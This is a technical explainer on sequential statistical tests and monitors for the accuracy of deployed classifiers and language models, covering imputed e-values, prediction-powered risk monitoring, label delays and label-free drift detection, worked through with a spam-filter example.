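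The first of these results probably comes mostly from the way the tests place their bets, rather than from the value of unlabelled data. According to the table, the verdicts can save at most about 40 of 250 steps when the correlation is weak and there are 30 unlabelled points. The corrected test in the main comparison, for instance, also allowed bets that the accuracy was below 50%. A one-sided version did better, though the imputed e-value still increased its power.

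The same doubt applies more strongly to the simulations of concept shift, where the imputed e-value was the strongest single test at both correlations. Tenzer and colleagues say this is because it is the only test that bets on unlabelled data against the null about subgroups. But under concept shift the unlabelled points have the same distribution whether or not the null is true, so all the evidence is in the labels, and the gain must come from betting on the labels more efficiently.

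The score also has to suit the alternative. When accuracy rose by 2 points in one subgroup and fell by 2 in the other, the imputed e-value and all its competitors performed poorly.

### Two language models and a health survey

In an experiment on real data, Tenzer and colleagues compared two small language models on mathematics questions. Both had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. The null data came from model A, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers tested whether model B, built on Qwen 2.5 7B, was more accurate.

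One experiment used each question's source as its subgroup, with 10 labelled and 90 unlabelled questions per step. Both models were right on 80% of the questions from GSM8K, a set of school problems. On AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra questions, model A was right on 50% and model B on 53.5%. The imputed e-value had more power than any other single test, although a question's source had a correlation of only 0.2 with correctness.

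The other experiment used Qwen 2.5 14B as a judge, which marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. Model A was 58% accurate and model B 59.4%, and each step added 10 labels. The best test on labels alone would need about 750 steps to detect this difference, and the experiment ran for 800. With 10 unlabelled answers per step, all the tests had low power, but adding the imputed e-value improved the combination of the others. With 60 unlabelled answers per step, the improvement was smaller.

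This second experiment depends on the judge having the same error rates for both models, but the judge belongs to the same family as model B. It passed 55.0% of model A's answers and 55.7% of model B's. Those figures would fit a judge that passes 76% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones for both models, but they would also fit many judges whose rates differ between the models. Tenzer and colleagues checked the type-I error by comparing a model with itself, and the rate of false rejections stayed below 5%. This is good evidence that the estimated null was accurate enough, but it doesn't show whether the judge favours one model over another, because a judge treats a model and its copy alike.

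In the health-insurance study, Tenzer and colleagues tested whether private coverage in California rose between 2017 and 2019. Each step used 50 labelled and 100 unlabelled census records, with features such as sex, income and disability. Refitting a large model to every dataset would have been too slow, so they used TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that takes the labelled records as part of its input. They drew only two null datasets per step, which limits each e-value to at most 3. Over 100 runs, the imputed e-value outperformed both the corrected test and the likelihood-ratio test on the labels.

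The label-shift assumption is that the distribution of features among insured people was the same in 2017 and 2019, and likewise among uninsured people. The paper reports an analysis that supports this assumption. A general rise in incomes over the two years would violate it, and the check for false rejections could not have detected that because it drew both samples from the same year.

### Combining e-values

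An auditor cannot know beforehand which test will be strongest. Tenzer and colleagues therefore multiply the wealth at each step by a weighted average of several e-values, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. Each e-value has a mean of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so the average does too, however the e-values depend on one another. The auditor may change the weights between steps, provided they depend only on past data. The paper uses the exponentiated gradient algorithm, a method from portfolio selection that moves weight towards the e-values that have been largest so far.

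The product of the e-values within a step may not be an e-value here, because the imputed e-value and the tests on labels use the same labels. For example, an e-value that is 0 or 2 with equal probability has a mean of 1, but the product of two copies of it is 0 or 4 and has a mean of 2.

When two e-values are independent, however, their product is valid and grows faster. For two equally strong tests of a small effect, log wealth grows 1.5 times as fast as with either test alone if they are averaged with equal weights, and twice as fast if they are multiplied. Under label shift, the labels and the unlabelled verdicts are independent, so the auditor could multiply the e-values from likelihood-ratio tests on each. This product would be a stronger competitor than the weighted average in the simulations.

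Every e-value in the average must keep a mean of at most 1 given all the past data that any of the tests has used. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) studies how to combine tests built on different information. Each e-value must also be valid. If the judge favours the rival, the imputed e-value grows because of that bias, the algorithm shifts weight towards it, and the combined test can reject falsely. Adding the imputed e-value to a corrected test therefore makes the result depend on the imputed e-value's shift assumption.

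### How the assumptions differ from those of the corrected estimate

If the auditor chooses at random which of the rival's decisions to label, the corrected estimate needs no null data, no history of the judge's errors and no assumption about how the new filter differs from an old one. In the example of the biased judge, the estimate of the rival's accuracy would be 88%. The sequential version by Csillag and colleagues would keep its 5% limit with the same judge.

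The imputed e-value also needs random labels, plus a large reference sample and a judge whose error rates carry over. In return, it can use verdicts that are only weakly related to the truth. At a correlation of 0.3, even the best weight raises the effective number of labels in the corrected estimate by at most 10%, while the best test under label shift, with 135 unlabelled points per step, cuts the number of steps by almost half.

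The corrected tests also work for any threshold, while the imputed e-value works only for the accuracy of the reference data. No reference filter exists for the auditor's 87% threshold, so to test it with the imputed e-value she would have to simulate the null. She could do this by generating decisions that are right 87% of the time and drawing verdicts using the judge's estimated error rates. With 400 labels, the estimated share of wrong decisions that the judge passes is based on about 40 cases and has a standard error of 6 points. That makes the simulated pass rate uncertain by 0.8 points, while the pass rates of an 87% filter and a 90% filter differ by only 2.3 points.

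## Monitoring a deployed classifier as its data change

The imputed e-value and most of the tests before it concern one fixed accuracy. After the auditor approves the filter, its accuracy can change from month to month because spammers change their wording or recipients change their minds about newsletters. She wants an alarm when the filter has become substantially worse, and she must be able to trust that alarm after months of daily checks.

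### An alarm on the running risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a test for this purpose that uses labels alone. Let R₀ be the filter's error rate before deployment and Rₜ its error rate at time step t. The running risk is the average since deployment,

R̄ₜ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₜ)/t.

The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds R₀ by more than a tolerance ε, which the auditor chooses. She tests it as follows:

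1. From labels collected before deployment, compute an upper bound U on R₀, with at most an α₀ chance that U is too low.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound Lₜ on the running risk from a confidence sequence, with at most an α₁ chance that any of these bounds is ever too high.
3. Raise the alarm at the first step where Lₜ > U + ε.

If the null is true, an alarm can occur only if U is below R₀ or some Lₜ is above the running risk, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α₀ + α₁. The loss must lie between known limits and the examples must be independent, but their distribution may change in any way at any time.

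The betting confidence sequence described earlier assumes that the error rate is constant. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a sequence by Howard and colleagues that covers an average of changing rates. It also corresponds to a gambler's wealth,

exp(bS + [b + ln(1 − b)]V),

where S is the total by which the observed losses exceed their true means, V is the sum of squared differences between each loss and the average of the earlier ones, and the bet b is between 0 and 1. The square bracket is negative, so noisy losses reduce the wealth. After averaging over many values of b, the largest S that keeps the wealth below 1/α₁, divided by t, is the margin between the observed average and Lₜ.

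The bound U adds to the delay. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas with 1,000 labels from before deployment, it was about 2.5 points above the estimated error rate. For a filter with an estimated error rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, that gap would raise the alarm threshold to 17.5%. The auditor can avoid this by fixing an absolute limit, such as 15%, and using her whole error budget for the confidence sequence. The examples below use that limit.

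The test responds only to losses, so it does not react to shifts that do little harm. If the filter errs on 5% of ordinary mail and 30% of newsletters, a rise in newsletters from 20% to 30% of mail raises its error rate from 10% to 12.5%. A test for any change in the mail would eventually raise an alarm, but this one should not unless newsletters exceed 40%. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on distorted ones and set the tolerance at 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently trigger the alarm. Moving the digits sideways or up and down did, although those images are probably the easiest for a person to read.

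### How averaging delays the alarm

Suppose the filter's error rate is 10% for 100 days and then jumps to 25%. The running risk rises slowly, because the 100 good days stay in the average. It passes 15% only after another 50 days, and until then the null hypothesis is true. In general, the wait is

stable days × (15% − 10%)/(new error rate − 15%).

| New error rate | After 30 stable days | After 100 stable days | After 365 stable days |
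|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30 days | 100 days | 365 days |
| 25% | 15 days | 50 days | 183 days |
| 40% | 6 days | 20 days | 73 days |

The auditor then needs more evidence before the lower bound crosses the limit. With ten labels a day and a jump to 25% after 100 stable days, the alarm would typically come about 110 days after the jump.

A change-point procedure reacts faster. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one that starts a new test at every time step and raises the alarm when any of them rejects. Lorden proved in 1971 that if each test has level α and nothing changes, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/α steps. With one new test a day at the 5% level, the guaranteed average is only 20 days. At the 0.1% level it is 1,000 days, but a betting test must then reach a wealth of 1,000 instead of 20. With the best bet, the test that starts on the day of the jump reaches that wealth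 in about 200 labels, or 20 days. In exchange, the auditor gives up the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and she should expect one if she monitors for long enough.

### Adding the judge's predictions

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, bring unlabelled data into the running-risk test. At each step the auditor draws a few current messages to label and a larger number to leave unlabelled, and the judge scores them all. The procedure has five steps:

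1. Before the batch arrives, choose the weight λ from earlier batches only, between 0 and a cap λₘₐₓ.
2. Compute the batch's corrected error rate, which is the weighted prediction-powered estimate applied to errors instead of correct decisions.
3. The result can lie anywhere from −λₘₐₓ to 1 + λₘₐₓ, so add λₘₐₓ and divide by 1 + 2λₘₐₓ to bring it between 0 and 1.
4. Average the rescaled rates over all batches so far, subtract the margin from the confidence sequence, and undo the rescaling to get Lₜ.
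5. Raise the alarm if Lₜ exceeds U + ε. The bound U can also use predictions, by pairing each label from before deployment with an equal share of unlabelled examples from the same period.

Zhang and colleagues compute the weight by applying the usual variance-minimising formula to the last 60 steps. They found that shorter windows worked better for sudden changes and longer ones for gradual changes.

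At each step, the only condition on the data is that the labelled and unlabelled messages come from the same current distribution. The judge's errors then cancel as they do in a single audit, so the corrected rate has mean Rₜ given the past. Today's mail can differ in any way from yesterday's or from the mail before deployment, so the guarantee needs no assumption of covariate shift or label shift. Even a concept shift, which leaves the verdicts unchanged, shows up in the fresh labels. A one-time audit with old labels needed reweighting because its labelled and unlabelled messages came from different distributions, and a monitor would lose its guarantee for the same reason if the auditor corrected this week's verdicts with last month's labels.

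The rescaling has a price. By an approximation in the appendix of the paper by Zhang and colleagues, a filter whose error rate is above the limit by Δ from the first day triggers the alarm after about

ln(1/α₁)/(bΔ + [b + ln(1 − b)]v)

steps, where v is the variance of each step's estimate. Predictions reduce v, but rescaling divides Δ by 1 + 2λₘₐₓ and v by the square of that number. The table applies the formula with one label and 15 unlabelled messages a step, a 5% error budget, a cap of 1 and the best bet for each case.

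| True error rate | Steps with labels alone | Steps with the running judge |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1,110 | 780 |
| 20% | 460 | 370 |
| 25% | 150 | 150 |
| 35% | 53 | 65 |

As with the corrected bets, predictions save the most labels when the filter's error rate is only slightly too high. When it is much too high, the rescaling wastes more labels than the judge's predictions save. Large batches increase this waste because the formula counts each batch as a single observation. With ten labels a step, an auditor using labels alone would need about 460 labels instead of 150 to detect an error rate of 25%. She can avoid this waste by pairing each label with its own share of the unlabelled messages and processing the pairs one at a time.

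### How much sooner the alarm came

Zhang and colleagues used one label and 15 unlabelled examples a step and allowed a total error budget of 25%, with 20 percentage points assigned to the confidence sequence. That is a loose standard, since up to a quarter of healthy classifiers could trigger an alarm at some point. Cutting the total to 5%, split in the same proportions, would double ln(1/α₁) and so roughly double the evidence needed for an alarm.

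Their first experiment monitored an image classifier as noise gradually degraded the pictures, with a much deeper network as the judge. The true running risk passed the limit at about step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised its alarm at around step 760 and the monitor using labels alone at around step 800, so predictions cut the delay by about a fifth. They also tried using the classifier as its own judge. Its predictions would give no information with right-or-wrong losses, just as the filter's own decisions gave none earlier, so they used a squared loss that depends on the classifier's confidence. The prediction-powered monitor then raised its alarm at about step 760 and the monitor using labels alone at about step 790.

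The second experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, on multiple-choice and similar questions. From step 200, the stream contained harder questions, chosen because another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had answered them wrongly. The risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with predictions and 530 without them. The next table shows the average alarm step with different judges.

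| Judge | Weight fixed at 1 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the best judge, the alarm came about 170 steps after the risk passed the limit, down from about 250. This used 80 fewer labels but took about 7,000 calls to the judge. At full weight, the weakest judge barely shortened the delay. Choosing the weight from past data shortened it by 11 to 21 steps with every judge, with larger gains for weaker judges. In separate tests with inaccurate judges, the monitor that chose its weight this way did about as well as labels alone, while full weight could do worse. The false alarm rate stayed below its target at every step.

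The labelling condition is unusually easy to meet in a third application, a radio receiver whose channel drifts as the user moves. The transmitter regularly sends pilot symbols that the receiver already knows, and these provide the labels. The ordinary data symbols are the unlabelled sample, and both kinds of symbol pass through the same channel at almost the same time. The prediction-powered monitor was again faster than a monitor that used labels alone.

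GLIDE, a Python library for evaluating AI systems with predictions, includes this kind of monitor. According to GLIDE's *Monitors*, the user sets an absolute limit, so there is no bound U and only one error budget. The software computes each batch's weight from all earlier batches, using a weight of 1 for the first, and clips the weight to a fixed range before rescaling the estimate.

GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates an AI assistant that hallucinates (makes things up) in 28% of conversations, against a limit of 30%. Each week it has 100 conversations, and people label 20 of them. Although the rate never changed, computing a fresh interval every week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the monitor gave none. In a second simulation, the rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. Its running average passed 30% in week 25, and the monitor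 raised its alarm in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%.

That example allows a 30% chance of a false alarm, and its implementation may not match the documentation. After 50 weeks without drift, the lower bound was 5.1 points below the running average. With a weight cap of 1 and the uniform average over bets that the documentation describes, the gap would be at least about 12 points. The example must therefore use a much smaller cap, another way of averaging the bets, or no rescaling. Without rescaling, the guarantee would not be exact.

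GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* also describes a test on 250 simulated streams with a sudden jump in the error rate. The monitor that used both predictions and labels detected the jump more often and sooner than the one that used labels alone. Both had false-alarm rates near zero, far below the allowed 20%.

### Testing the current error rate

Instead of testing the running average, the auditor can test whether the error rate is acceptable at every step. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) does this with a betting test. Its null hypothesis is that the expected loss at each step, given the past, is at most the limit, so a single day with an expected loss above the limit makes it false. Suppose the limit is 15% and the filter errs on 8% of messages on weekdays and 20% at weekends. Its average error rate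 is 11.4%, so the running-average null is true, but the stepwise null is false. The choice between the two tests depends on whether bad weekends are a reason to withdraw the filter.

A betting test of the current rate can also be slow after a long stable period. If the auditor always uses the bet of 0.784 from the earlier example, a filter with a 10% error rate reduces her wealth by about 6% per label. If the error rate jumps to 25% after 1,000 such labels, it would have to stay there for another 1,800 labels to bring her wealth back to 1. She should therefore choose each bet from recent labels, and bet nothing while the recent error rate is below 15%. The window of recent data then affects only the bet, so the hypothesis and the error guarantee are unchanged.

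Csillag and colleagues applied their corrected bets to the same kind of null. They monitored a classifier that predicts the type of forest cover, and labelled only 0.5% of the stream. A second model predicted whether the classifier was wrong and was updated with each new label. They set the error limit at the classifier's validation error plus a tolerance. When the data did not change, none of the methods rejected. When Csillag and colleagues corrupted a growing share of the labels, the corrected test rejected much sooner than the test that used only the labelled points. A version that chose which points to label rejected slightly sooner than that, but used slightly more labels.

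Imputation raised its alarm first, before the true error rate had passed the limit. Its e-value was very large, so one could not tell from it that the alarm was false. The example is useful, but the paper plots only one stream for each condition and does not report how often each method raises false alarms.

They then looked for any change in the classifier's error rate, including an improvement. The procedure starts a new confidence sequence at every step and declares a change when no single error rate is inside all of them. It found a sudden change accurately with the corrected bets, but found no change with the labelled points alone at the same labelling rate.

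### Monitors that use no new labels

Some monitors do without labels after deployment. Their logic follows from the identity used earlier to bound accuracy with a nearly perfect judge, here written for errors:

error rate = (share of decisions the judge fails) − (share it fails wrongly) + (share that are errors it passes).

On unlabelled data, the auditor can observe only the first term. If she drops the last term and replaces the second with its value from before deployment, she gets a lower bound on the error rate, as long as the judge's false reports have not become too common.

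In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors. They use labelled data from before deployment to choose a cutoff for the predicted error that separates large errors from small ones. After deployment, they use a confidence sequence to track the share of observations above the cutoff. Their guarantee assumes that the share of all observations so far that are wrongly flagged as large errors never exceeds its value before deployment.

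Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four tabular datasets, with models trained on little or no data from certain subgroups. The error predictors were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors, but they ranked observations well enough to be useful. Fewer than 20% of flagged observations were false reports before deployment. Afterwards the figure was almost always below 25%, but sometimes reached 40%. These results give the assumption less support than they seem to, because it concerns false reports as a share of all observations rather than of flagged ones. If the number of flags doubles and a fifth of them are still false, that share doubles too. They acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold exactly, but found only small violations in realistic settings.

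*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker condition, which allows false reports to exceed their earlier share by as much as the share of errors that the judge misses. Its monitor is for models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data after deployment. Such models can cope with some shifts, but their accuracy sometimes falls almost to zero. The monitor uses the model's own uncertainty as the judge. After each adjustment, it runs the new model on the old labelled data and chooses a new cutoff for the uncertainty. In the paper's tests on several datasets, types of shift and methods of adaptation, the monitor reliably detected excessive risk without raising false alarms.

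The spam filter shows how the weaker condition can fail. Before deployment, the running judge marks 10.7% of decisions wrong, including right decisions that make up 2.7% of the total. Subtracting these gives a lower bound of 8% on the filter's error rate. Suppose a change in writing style makes the judge mark 15% of right decisions wrong instead of 3%, while the filter's error rate stays at 10%. The judge now marks 21.5% of all decisions wrong. The bound still subtracts only 2.7%, so it rises to 18.8%, and the auditor gets a false alarm.

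The opposite failure occurs if recipients start to object to newsletters and the filter's error rate doubles. The verdicts do not change, so the bound stays at 8% and the monitor raises no alarm. A missed error loosens the bound without invalidating it, so the absence of an alarm from a label-free monitor is weak evidence that the error rate has not risen. In the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the monitor of Schirmer and colleagues raised no alarm in the period studied.

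Zhang and colleagues also combine the two approaches for streams where labels arrive only at every k-th step. They use the corrected estimate at labelled steps and the label-free bound at the others. This was faster than using labels alone, but the guarantee depends on the label-free bound's assumption at every unlabelled step.

### Late labels and selective labels

Labels often arrive days or months after the prediction. The test of Podkopaev and Ramdas still works if whole batches of labels are late, but the alarm is delayed by at least as much. For the prediction-powered version, the auditor has to store each day's verdicts and combine them with that day's labels once they arrive.

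The delay before a label arrives must not depend on whether the filter was right. Suppose the filter handles ten sampled messages a day and gets one wrong. People report each error the next day, but right decisions count as confirmed only after a week without complaint. After ten days the auditor has labels for nine errors and 27 right decisions, so the error rate appears to be 25% when it is really 10%. She should leave a batch out of the average until all its labels have arrived.

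A deployed model can also change which outcomes people see. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) examines a model that predicts whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. Clinicians who trust the model arrange follow-up appointments for the patients it flags, which prevent some readmissions. Suppose 60 of every 100 flagged patients would return without follow-up, and follow-up prevents half of these returns. If clinicians arrange it for every flagged patient, only 30 return, and the model appears to be right for 30% of them instead of 60%. As clinicians trust the model more, its measured performance falls, and a monitor that compares predictions with observed outcomes may raise a false alarm. Follow-up can also hide a real decline in performance among patients the model marks as low-risk, because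 those who go without it tend to be patients clinicians also consider safe.

Feng and colleagues therefore define performance by the outcomes patients would have under a given treatment. To estimate it, the hospital can assign follow-up at random, or weight each patient by the inverse of their probability of receiving the treatment they got, much as active inference weights each labeled example by the inverse of its probability of being labeled. Weighting fails if every patient of some kind gets the same treatment.

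A monitor can test one of three hypotheses: that predictions are right often enough on average, that they are right often enough within chosen subgroups, or that predicted risks are not too extreme for any kind of patient. The last is the strictest, and testing it can reveal a problem soonest. But it may be rejected because of a very small group of patients, or because the model was badly calibrated from the start.

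Recipients complain about spam in their inbox but rarely check their spam folder, so legitimate messages that the filter blocks almost never get a label. The auditor would not find these errors by using a better judge or collecting complaints for longer. She has to draw her daily sample from all incoming mail, before the filter sorts it, and ask people to label the blocked messages too.
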